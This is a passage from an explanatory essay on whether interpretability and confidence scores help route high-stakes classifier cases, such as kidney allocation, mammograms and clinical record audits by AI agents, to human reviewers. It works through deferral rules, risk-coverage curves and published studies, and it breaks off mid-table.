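# Does interpretability help people catch the mistakes of high-stakes AI classifiers?

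## What is the argument for interpretability in human review?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a scan, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. Most classifiers also give each category a score, and the organisation running the classifier has to decide how to use it. Where a mistake can deprive somebody of a diagnosis, a loan or their liberty, the organisation often keeps people involved. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on how people make decisions with AI assistance, in tasks from bail and loan approval to reading chest X-rays. It gave the usual reasons for combining the two: full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns, while purely manual work can be slow and inaccurate. So the classifier decides some cases, and a reviewer, the person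 who decides or can change the outcome, handles others.

Interpretability is the effort to make a model's workings understandable to people. One argument for using it in human review is that someone who understands how a classifier reaches its outputs can predict where it will fail, send those cases to reviewers, and give the reviewers something to check the outputs against. This argument may be right, but each part of it needs its own evidence.

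### From a score to a reviewer

The allocation of donor kidneys in the United States illustrates these steps. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. Under national rules, organisations that procure kidneys offer each one to compatible candidates in order of priority, and a kidney that many candidates refuse deteriorates during the process. The organisation may therefore depart from the order to place the kidney quickly, which passes over people higher on the list. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this choice and tested on the records of 21,574 kidneys.

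The score is the estimated probability, p, that somebody accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. To turn the score into a decision, the researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to the mistake of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order, and 0.5 to the mistake of taking an easy-to-place kidney out of it. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for leaving it. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the system keeps the normal order when p is above 2/3 and leaves it when p is below.

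Suppose a hypothetical kidney has an estimate of 70%. Based on that score alone, the system would keep the order. But the researchers also computed a 99% confidence interval for the estimate, using similar kidneys outside the training data. If that interval runs from 61% to 78%, it contains the threshold, so the true probability could favour either action. A routing rule determines which cases the classifier settles and which go to a reviewer. Pollack and colleagues ran two models side by side. The system acts if at least one model produces an interval wholly on one side of the threshold and the other model does not contradict it. Otherwise, it defers the case to a reviewer. The system settled 93.5% of the kidneys (its coverage) and deferred 1,393.

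In practice, a deferred kidney could go to a person, who would look at the donor's record, and perhaps the models' output, before deciding. In the study, a third model, which was more accurate but opaque, stood in for that person. The researchers therefore tested the process leading up to human review, but not the review itself.

Many simpler routing rules rank predictions by a confidence score, a number meant to order them from most to least likely to be correct, and send the lowest-ranked ones to people. If the score is also calibrated, predictions given 80% are right 80% of the time. Such a rule misses confident errors, which are wrong predictions with high scores. A score that worked on the training data may also stop working under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from the cases the model learned from. Much of the hope for interpretability is that it will help with these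 two problems.

### Readable models and added explanations

An interpretable model is one whose own computation a person can read. Pollack and colleagues require that a decision rule define each prediction. For example, a rule might give the probability of early acceptance when the kidney's risk index is below one value and the donor's creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is below another. One of their two models is a decision tree, and the other is a set of 80 rules extracted from a much larger collection of trees. Using the readable tree instead of the opaque model lowered accuracy on test kidneys slightly, from 81.5% to 78.8%.

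With a post hoc explanation, the model stays opaque, and a separate method explains the prediction afterward, for example by listing the inputs that moved the score most or drawing a heat map over an X-ray. The explanation may not match the model's computation, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead.

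Readable models and post hoc methods can both explain either a single prediction or a whole model, and different people need each kind of explanation. A reviewer placing one kidney wants the rule that kidney met, while a developer wants to see all the rules. Pollack and colleagues listed the 113 rules behind their system's decisions and had an AI agent compare them with published medical research, marking which to keep, reconsider or reverse. They told the agent to look most closely at rules that take a kidney out of the normal order because of high creatinine, since high creatinine might need to be interpreted differently in cases of acute kidney injury. Nobody can do this check by reading explanations of single predictions as they arrive. The researchers call the audit exploratory, and they did not measure whether it found real errors.

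Large neural networks have no list of rules to read, so researchers examine their internal activity, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from that activity. A concept bottleneck model is a compromise. It first predicts features that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then uses only those features to predict the category. An expert who sees a wrong feature can correct it and have the model recompute its answer.

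### The four claims

Stated in full, the argument makes four claims.

1. Understanding a model reveals where it will fail. The developer gains first, because a known weakness can be repaired or at least announced.
2. That knowledge picks cases for review better than a confidence score does. The gain goes to the operator, the organisation that runs the classifier and has a fixed number of reviewer hours to spend.
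3. A reviewer who receives an explanation decides better. This helps the reviewer, and the person whose case it is.
4. The gain survives real working conditions: heavy caseloads, little time, and errors rare enough that a reviewer may go hours without meeting one. The operator depends on this most, having paid for the rest.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), is the clearest recent statement of the link between failure prediction and routing. It proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it enables outside the field, including decisions about deployment. It argues that interpretability "enables predictions about where models will fail", which help in choosing whether to return a model's answer or escalate the case. It also distinguishes audiences much as the four claims do. Deployment engineers need explanations of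 errors, domain experts need explanations tied to the features of their own field, and end users need a plain rationale that helps them trust or override an output.

The position paper relies on two studies for failure prediction. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers on strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two rules equally well. One rule counts a string as valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. All 270 models scored at least 99% on ordinary test data, so the researchers could not tell from accuracy which rule a model had learned. They then looked at the models' attention patterns, which record how strongly a network weighs each part of its input. Models whose patterns tracked the nesting usually followed the nesting rule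 on new strings where the two rules disagree. But some of the network parts with these patterns worked against the nesting rule, so a pattern can help predict failure without correctly explaining the mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their goal to the tolerances that engineers state for an instrument. They call their result a proof of concept, which seems right given that they tested tiny models on strings of brackets.

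The other study, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to comparing interpretability directly with confidence scores. It tried to predict whether a language model's answer was correct across five tasks, including one where the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Its strongest method uses a part of the network that earlier research found to carry a necessary intermediate result. The method copies the state of that part from the new case into runs on cases already checked, and tests whether the output changes to match. If it does, the model is probably still solving the task in the way that worked before. On familiar data this did about as well as the confidence score or slightly better. After a shift, such as a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, it beat the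 earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The study involved no reviewers, but its result supports both failure prediction and better ranking for tasks whose mechanism is already known.

Two of the position paper's authors, Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez, are themselves uncertain how far this argument holds. They also co-wrote *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which argues for anticipating failures from a model's internals and then grades the available tools. It sets three standards for claims about a model's workings: they should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods it considers meets all three. On prediction, the standard that matters here, it rates probes and sparse autoencoders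 (networks that split internal activity into separate features) as "maybe", and concept bottleneck models and attention as no. The grade for attention is hard to reconcile with the bracket experiment, which predicted behaviour from attention patterns.

Less evidence supports the step from failure prediction to routing. To show the value of routing, Orgad and colleagues cite a system that cut costs by up to 98% while matching the performance of the language model GPT-4. They acknowledge in an appendix that this system relies on a separate scoring function and not on interpretability, so it shows only that good routing is valuable, which few people doubt. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) addresses interpretability more directly, suggesting as future work that a probe could flag the cases in which a language model is likely to err and pass them to people.

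In their position paper, Orgad and colleagues note that explanations do not reliably improve reviewers' performance, and they ask for experiments with human subjects. Such experiments should compare explanations with other kinds of assistance, because an explanation that is better than no assistance may still add nothing to a prediction shown with a confidence score. Lai and colleagues describe several options: a reviewer can receive the prediction alone, or with an uncertainty estimate, an explanation, or figures on the model's past performance.

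Some interpretability methods also assume a good reviewer. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) point out that work on concept bottlenecks usually assumes an expert who notices when to step in and then always corrects the right thing. They call both assumptions unrealistic, given what experts cost and how often people err. They instead train the model to defer when a person is more likely to be right, and to explain why it defers. This model performed well, but it sent people more cases.

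*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on AI systems in production, found that continuous manual checking raises cost and mental workload, and that reviewers may apply different standards of correctness. It recommends selective oversight and lists open questions about when to call in a person, which cases to review first and who should review them.

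### What each claim is worth: an example

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers have time for 1,000 cases, and the ones routed to them contain 300 of the errors. The other 200 errors go out unreviewed. If the routing rule picks the cases with the lowest confidence scores, those 200 are the errors the classifier made with higher confidence. The reviewers decide 85% of their cases correctly, so they leave 150 wrong. Together with the 200 unreviewed errors, that makes 350, down from 500.

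| Situation | Errors in the 9,000 settled cases | Errors in the 1,000 reviewed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Review at 85% accuracy | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Better routing, which captures 360 errors | 140 | 150 | 290 |
| Explanations raise accuracy to 88% | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Better routing and 88% accuracy | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Explanations lower accuracy to 75% | 200 | 250 | 450 |
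| Reviewers at 70% accuracy | 200 | 300 | 500 |

In general, if the routing sends C of the 500 errors to review and reviewers have accuracy a, the number of errors left is (500 − C) + 1,000 × (1 − a). Review reduces errors only if a is greater than 1 − C/1,000, which is the classifier's own accuracy on the reviewed cases. Here that is 70%, and reviewers who do worse add more errors than they remove. A reviewer who approves every classification is also 70% accurate, so the number of errors stays the same.

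The accuracy reviewers need to break even depends on which cases are routed to them. A random thousand would contain about 50 errors, so the classifier would be 95% accurate on it, and reviewers who are 85% accurate would raise the total number of errors to 600. Good routing gives reviewers a chance to be useful. Capturing 60 more errors in the routed thousand would reduce the total as much as a six-point gain in reviewer accuracy, but the newly captured cases may be hard for people as well. If reviewer accuracy falls from 85% to 79% on the new mix, the total is back at 350.

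The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of reviewer mistake. Suppose the classifier has only two categories, so overriding a wrong prediction always corrects it. Reviewers with 85% accuracy might correct 200 of the 300 errors and let 100 stand, which is over-reliance (following the classifier when it is wrong). They might also overturn 50 of its 700 correct predictions, which is under-reliance. In the remaining 850 cases, they show appropriate reliance. If explanations raise accuracy to 88%, the reviewers may have caught 30 more errors, or they may have caught no more errors but overturned 20 correct predictions instead of 50. Both changes leave 120 errors, but only in the first do people catch more of the classifier's mistakes.

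Even at 75%, the system makes 450 errors, fewer than the classifier makes alone. It would still show complementarity, meaning that a person and a classifier together do better than either alone, if people deciding all 10,000 cases unaided would make more than 450 errors. An operator who compared only the classifier alone with the classifier plus reviewers who see explanations would report a success and miss that the explanations had led to 100 more errors.

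### When the gain is an assumption

Researchers in other fields have begun to build on the argument as if it were settled. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) work out how an insurer might price cover for the harm caused by a classifier's errors. They measure risk as the average loss in the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. To account for human oversight, they multiply this risk by 1 − ξ·g(ζ). Here ζ is the model's transparency, from 0 for a black box to 1 for a fully transparent model, and g(ζ) rises with it from 0 to 1. ξ, which is between 0 and 1, is the classifier's risk divided by the same risk for people working without it.

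This reflects an explicit "modeling assumption" that interpretability lets people catch a fraction ξ·g(ζ) of the errors. The benefit can level off as readers tire, or jump once an explanation is good enough to follow, but in every version it rises with transparency. The formula therefore cannot represent the table row in which reviewers drop from 85% to 75% with explanations, and a more transparent model always gets a lower premium. The formula also assumes that reviewers are quite effective. When ξ is 0.5, people whose own tail risk is twice the classifier's still remove half of the classifier's risk if the model is fully transparent.

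The case study, on AI-assisted mammography, does not supply the missing measurement. It redefines ζ as the share of examinations that a radiologist reviews. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki take the radiologist's fee from the Medicare schedule, but they assume ξ = 0.5, the shape of g and the way costs grow. With these inputs, the model recommends reviewing 33% of screening examinations and 46% of diagnostic ones. At 33%, the formula implies that tail risk falls by about 9.5%, but that number comes entirely from the assumed curve. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki say that the right level of oversight needs empirical calibration in each setting.

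Their work does correct one simplification in the table above, which counts all errors equally. In their screening setting, a missed cancer costs on average ten times as much as a false alarm, and 82 times as much in the worst scenarios. A reviewer who catches a few more missed cancers but raises many more false alarms could therefore make more errors overall and still reduce the total cost.

Regulators can make the same assumption. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration require that clinicians be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and a developer can easily offer a transparent design as proof that they can. *Interpretability without actionability* recommends that regulators ask instead for empirical evidence that the tools help people detect and correct errors.

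## How well can a confidence score choose the cases for review?

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score with each prediction, so interpretability improves routing to human review only if it exposes errors that the score misses. How much it could help depends on how well the score alone selects cases, and judging that requires a definition of a good routing rule.

### When a review is worth its price

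C. K. Chow worked out the oldest such rule, for machines that read printed characters, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose every error counts as a loss of 1, every review counts as a loss of c, and the reviewer is always right. If the classifier's most probable category has probability q, letting the classifier decide the case has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the operator should send the case for review when 1 − q is greater than c. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give the equivalent rule that the classifier should predict only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If a review counts as a tenth of the loss from an error, the classifier decides the cases where its confidence is at least 90%.

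In high-stakes work, one kind of error is usually far worse than the other. For example, in a screening test, a missed positive might carry a loss of 20, a false alarm a loss of 1, and a perfect review a loss of 0.5. If p is the probability that a case is positive, calling it negative has an expected loss of 20p, and calling it positive has an expected loss of 1 − p.

| Probability of being positive | Cost of calling it negative | Cost of calling it positive | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
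|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Negative |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.55 | 11.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Positive |

Calling the case negative has a lower expected loss than review when 20p is below 0.5, so when p is below 0.025. Calling it positive has a lower expected loss than review when 1 − p is below 0.5, so when p is above 0.5. Cases with p between 0.025 and 0.5 go to the reviewer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) use a similar rule in *Predict Responsibly*. They fit two thresholds to the output of an existing classifier and pass on the cases between them.

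Sending the least confident cases to review would give a different result. A case at p = 0.04 should go to the reviewer even though the classifier gives it a 96% chance of being negative, while the classifier should settle a case at p = 0.55 even though it gives that case only a 55% chance of being positive. When costs are this unequal, the operator should rank cases by the expected cost of letting the classifier settle them, which can be calculated from the same score.

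The calculation also assumes a perfect reviewer. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the positives they see but raise no false alarms. The expected loss from a review is then 0.5 + 2p, and the band where review is the best choice shrinks to between about 0.028 and 0.167. For a case with p = 0.3, calling it positive without review now has a lower expected loss than reviewing it.

### Ranking matters more than calibration

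These thresholds are probabilities, so they work only if the score is calibrated. If a classifier gives every case in a group a 2% chance of being positive when 5% of them are, it will call them all negative. The expected loss is then 1 per case, twice what it would be with a perfect review.

An operator with a fixed number of reviewer hours and roughly equal error costs only needs the score to rank errors near the bottom, and the exact values hardly matter. Squaring every score would ruin the calibration but leave the same cases at the bottom. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives no reason to review one case before another. Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. With some labelled cases, an operator can map each score to the accuracy observed at that score, but a mapping that keeps the scores in order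 cannot move a confident error closer to the bottom.

A risk-coverage curve shows how well the score ranks cases. The operator starts with the classifier settling every case, then raises the threshold step by step and plots the error rate among the settled cases (the risk) against the share of cases settled (the coverage). In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 500 errors, the risk is 5% at full coverage and 2.2% once the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases go to review. The better routing rule lowers it to 1.6%. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would stay flat at 5%.

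The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A score unrelated to correctness has an area of 0.05 in this example. A perfect ranking would put all 500 errors at the bottom, so the risk would stay at zero up to 95% coverage and the area would be about 0.0013. The best possible area for a classifier with error rate e is e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). A classifier that gets 10% of cases wrong would therefore have an area of about 0.0052 even with a perfect ranking, four times as high as in this example. Researchers who want to judge only the ranking subtract the best possible area and report the excess.

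Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer the full area when a confidence method also changes the classifier, because avoiding an error helps an operator as much as catching one. They add that a single point on the curve may suit a particular application better. That seems right for most operators. A clinic that can review 10% of its scans has little use for an average that includes the risk at 30% coverage, where 70% of scans would need review.

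### Allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes

Chow's rule gives every review the same price, as if reviewers were equally good at all cases. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the reviewer's own loss on each case and called the approach learning to defer. For training case i, let s be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the classifier settles it. Training then minimises the sum, over all cases, of

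(1 − s) × (classifier's loss on case i) + s × (reviewer's loss on case i).

If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, choosing which cases to defer becomes the older problem with a fixed penalty for deferring. Otherwise, the two problems can have different solutions. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide.

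When the loss counts only errors, settling a case leads to an error with probability 1 − q, and deferring it leads to one with probability 1 − h, where h is the probability that the reviewer gets this particular case right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the optimal system defers when h is at least q. If each review also adds a penalty c to the loss, the system should defer when h − c is at least q, which reduces to Chow's rule when h is 1.

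In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has time to check one of two cases. On the first, the classifier is 60% likely to be right and the reviewer 55%. On the second, the classifier is 90% likely to be right and the reviewer 98%. If the case with the lower confidence score goes to review, the reviewer gets the first case, and the expected number of correct decisions falls from 1.50 to 1.45. Reviewing the second case instead would raise it to 1.58.

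Interpretability may help the operator estimate q, but not h. Estimating h requires a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases with known answers.

One way to use the record is to train the classifier as usual, train another model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compare the two predictions for each new case. This works badly in an example from Mozannar and Sontag, where the data contain two groups and the reviewer is always right on the larger one. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary, trained on all the data, classifies neither group well. Training it mainly on the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the reviewer would work better.

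They solve this by training the classifier and the routing rule together, with "defer" as an extra category. The network divides a total of 1 among the ordinary categories and deferral. The training loss for a case is −log of the share given to the true category, plus −log of the share given to deferral if the reviewer was right on that case. Let h be the probability that the reviewer is right on a case, and q the true probability of its most likely category. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each ordinary category's share settles at its true probability divided by 1 + h, and deferral's share settles at h divided by 1 + h. Picking the largest share therefore means deferring when h is greater than q.

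*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, which sends each case to the decision-maker with the lowest expected cost, counting both likely errors and the consultation fee. This covers the unequal costs in the screening example and differences between reviewers. The paper also cites recent findings that networks trained with losses that treat deferral as an extra category can underfit, meaning that they miss patterns in the data, even though the theory guarantees the right answer in the limit.

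The larger practical problem is how much labelling the record requires. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) compared its method with others that needed every expert to label 8,000 images of skin lesions, or 50,000 small everyday photographs, and a change in the team can require retraining. Bary and colleagues' method needs no such training. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible categories that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The system accepts the category if there is only one in the set, and otherwise sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those categories apart. This method reached comparable accuracy with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. But Bary and colleagues simulated their nine skin-lesion experts, and Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers, so how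 well these results apply to real people depends on how closely the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

### The standard score against its rivals

Most operators have no estimate of h and route cases by an approximation of q, usually the maximum softmax probability. A neural classifier computes a raw score for each category. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the confidence score is the largest of these, 93.6%.

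Researchers have proposed many replacements. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues noted that four research communities were working on them, each with its own measures and baselines. They ran methods from all four through the same tests, using two types of image classifier and six image collections. The tests included ordinary images, blurred and otherwise corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of familiar categories, and categories absent from the training data.

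No other method beat the softmax probability across this range. Either the plain score or its average over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each run, was the best or close to the best on everything except entirely new categories. On those, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often did better, mainly when the images were very different from the training images.

Some alternatives beat the plain softmax score on individual datasets. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true category, had an AURC of 0.005 on tissue slides, half that of the plain score. It did worse on photographs from wildlife cameras, with an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062 for the plain score. An operator with enough labelled cases might therefore find a better method for a particular task, but could not have chosen it from published results on other tasks.

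Even the best available score may not be good. On the tissue slides, with the plain score, the average error rate among settled cases (the AURC) rose from 1.0% on ordinary test images to 14.3% under distribution shift for one of the two classifiers. Part of that increase came from the classifier making more mistakes, which no ranking could have prevented.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a fault in how computers usually calculate the score. When a softmax probability is very close to 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so many cases tie for the highest score. For one very accurate classifier, this lowered the AUROC (the chance that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one) from 94.9% to 85.9%. The rounding changed each affected probability by less than a millionth, which is too little to matter for calibration, and did not change the classifier's accuracy. Using 64-bit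 arithmetic fixes most of the problem.

### Confident errors and the model's internal features

Even with exact arithmetic, some wrong predictions rank near the top by confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) trace part of the problem to how much information the softmax probability leaves out. Just before its output, one network they tested represents each image as a point in 768 dimensions, which the confidence score reduces to a single number. At any point, a small movement in one direction changes the score, while small movements in the 767 directions perpendicular to it have almost no effect. Two images can therefore get the same score even though one resembles the correctly classified images of its category and the other does not.

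Their detector, CANARY, measures that difference. It starts from the training images that the network classified correctly and removes the 512 directions in which their representations vary most, because these largely carry category information that the softmax probability already reflects. In this network, 256 dimensions remain. For a new image, CANARY calculates the distance, within those dimensions, to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted category. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that category. The detector then converts the distance and the softmax probability into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, and combines them as

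w × ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile).

The weight w is the only number tuned for each network, and it is tuned on ordinary images. On the five main networks it was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the score still depends mostly on the softmax probability.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on 77 shifted sets of images with each of five networks, 385 tests in all. By excess area, it matched or improved on the softmax probability in 382 of them, and the three losses were within the variation between repeated runs. These tests are far from independent, because 75 of the 77 sets apply 15 types of corruption at five strengths to the same photographs. The typical gain was also less impressive than the count. Using CANARY instead of the softmax probability lowered the average excess area from 0.0875 to 0.0780 on the network where the softmax probability ranked images worst, but only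 from 0.0582 to 0.0578 on the one where it ranked them best.

CANARY tends to help more when the softmax probability is worse at ranking errors on ordinary images, so an operator can estimate the benefit before deployment. Natural shifts also produced larger gains than artificial ones. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one network's excess area fell by a fifth, from 0.128 to 0.102. On photographs that researchers collected because classifiers get them wrong, the same network's AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.680, which means a wrong prediction is still ranked as more reliable than a correct one about a third of the time. CANARY also cannot detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong category.

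People can't interpret the signal that CANARY adds, because the 256 dimensions don't correspond to named concepts. A reviewer who saw the distance would learn only that the image is unusual. A model's internals can therefore improve routing without anyone understanding the model, so an interpretable method has to be compared with detectors like this one as well as with the softmax probability.

Shin and Kim tried one tool from interpretability research, replacing the step that removes the main directions with a sparse autoencoder. Without the softmax probability, the resulting distance had an AUROC of 0.726, about 2 points below the version in CANARY and 4 points below a version matched for how much of the representation it could reconstruct. They explain that the autoencoder uses a different small set of features for each image, so the parts left over are hard to compare across images. This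 is weak evidence about readable features in general, because the distance used only the part of the representation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, while detectors based on concepts that people can name would use the features themselves.

### Confidence that a language model states

Operators of language models often have no access to internal features or even softmax probabilities, so they prompt the model to state its confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested using this stated confidence to choose cases for review, with 16 AI agents that audit patient records. Each of the 750 cases is a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and answers yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous, so it works as a classifier with four categories. It also gives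 its confidence as a percentage, and cases below a threshold go to a clinician.

The combined system's reliability is the share of all cases that end with the right answer, whether the agent or a clinician decided them. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. For each agent, they used half the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A threshold passed if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the combined system's reliability reached the target. A threshold that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it often fails on new ones, so they chose thresholds that beat the target by five points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin passed, compared with 46% without it.

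The table shows seven of the agents at a target of 76%. Accuracy and AUROC come from the half used to choose the threshold, and the last two columns from the half used to test it.

| Model | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% (did not pass) |
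| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its stated confidence is worse at separating its errors from its correct answers. Across all 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well confidence separated the two, so an operator cannot infer one from the other. The AUROC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, well below the roughly 0.85 that softmax probability achieves on ordinary images, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

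The review burdens in the table depend on how many different confidence percentages an agent states, as well as on how well it ranks its errors. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranks its errors best of all the agents but sends nearly twice as many cases to review as MiniMax M3, which is equally accurate. The agents state only a few different percentages, from 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36 for GPT-5.4-mini. All cases with the same stated confidence fall on the same side of any threshold, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove many reviews at once. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability 11 points above the target, so an operator who needed only the target reliability would still have extra cases to review.

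Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Suppose an agent does so on 73% of cases and is right on 75% of those. If it settles them and reviewers who are right 90% of the time decide the rest, overall reliability is 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.90, or about 79%. That is below the 81% required when choosing a threshold, and because the tied cases all have the same score, the only stricter option is to review everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up in this position. A signal that separated right from wrong answers within the tied group would reduce the number of cases needing review, so methods that look inside the model have more room to help here than with a good image classifier.

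The review percentages also depend on the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy. No clinician reviewed the referred cases, and Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that cases selected for low confidence may be harder than average for people too. They calculate that clinicians would have to get at least 67.7% of the referred cases right for Claude Sonnet 5 to pass, and at least 85.1% for MiniMax M3.

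## Does routing by score work once real reviewers are involved?

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume how often reviewers decide deferred cases correctly. Most tests of routing take that figure from old records instead. A researcher collects past cases with known outcomes, runs the classifier on them, and looks up what a doctor decided at the time without AI. The researcher then counts the doctor's decision for cases the routing rule defers and the classifier's answer for the rest. Researchers can compare thousands of rules on one set of records, at no risk to patients. But the method assumes that reviewers will decide deferred cases as if no classifier existed.

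### Routing tested on old records

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, used this method to test a system called CoDoC. Hospitals often buy diagnostic classifiers that they can't modify or retrain, so CoDoC works as an add-on that needs only a score for each image from the classifier. It learns when to defer from past cases where the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are known.

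Two measures describe how well a reader does in screening. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. The operator chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the deferral rule with the highest value of

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

When the classifier calls an image positive, deferring to the clinician changes the outcome only if the clinician would call it negative. That is a gain if the patient is healthy and a loss if the patient is ill. Suppose a band of scores just above the classifier's threshold contains 2% of all healthy patients, whom the clinician correctly cleared, and 1% of all ill patients, whom the clinician missed. Deferring the whole band would raise specificity by two points and lower sensitivity by one. With λ at 0.5, the gain is 0.010 and the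 loss is 0.005, so CoDoC defers. With λ at 0.8, the gain is 0.004 and the loss is 0.008, so it uses the classifier's result. For images the classifier calls negative, CoDoC weighs the illnesses the clinician would catch against the false alarms they would raise.

This is a simple form of learning to defer, in which the system uses only a new case's score. When the record is short, the shares vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference with a large record but gave better rules with fewer than about 1,000 cases.

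CoDoC, which divides cases between a classifier and radiologists, was tested on the mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. That process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, compared with 64.9% and 93.9% for the classifier alone. CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9% at one setting, and 71.0% and 95.1% at another. The first setting would reduce the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the number of readings per mammogram from 2.1 to 0.7.

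CoDoC was less useful for tuberculosis. In Bangladesh, radiologists and five commercial classifiers read the same chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test. Routing raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the classifiers, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It gave no clear improvement for the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether any rule based on the score could have done better, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed deferral in up to ten separate ranges of scores and picked those ranges using the test cases. The result is therefore an upper limit on what a rule chosen without seeing the test cases could achieve, and it was barely above the classifier alone.

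An operator with similar records can run this check before paying for reviewers. If the result is poor, an interpretability method could still improve the outcome, but only if reviewers are right on some of the cases the classifier gets wrong and the method can find those cases.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) applies a simpler rule to mammograms from the German screening programme. The classifier decides that an examination is normal if its score is below a lower threshold, and suspicious if its score is above an upper one. A radiologist decides the examinations in between without seeing the classifier's prediction. The table gives the results on 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

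| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
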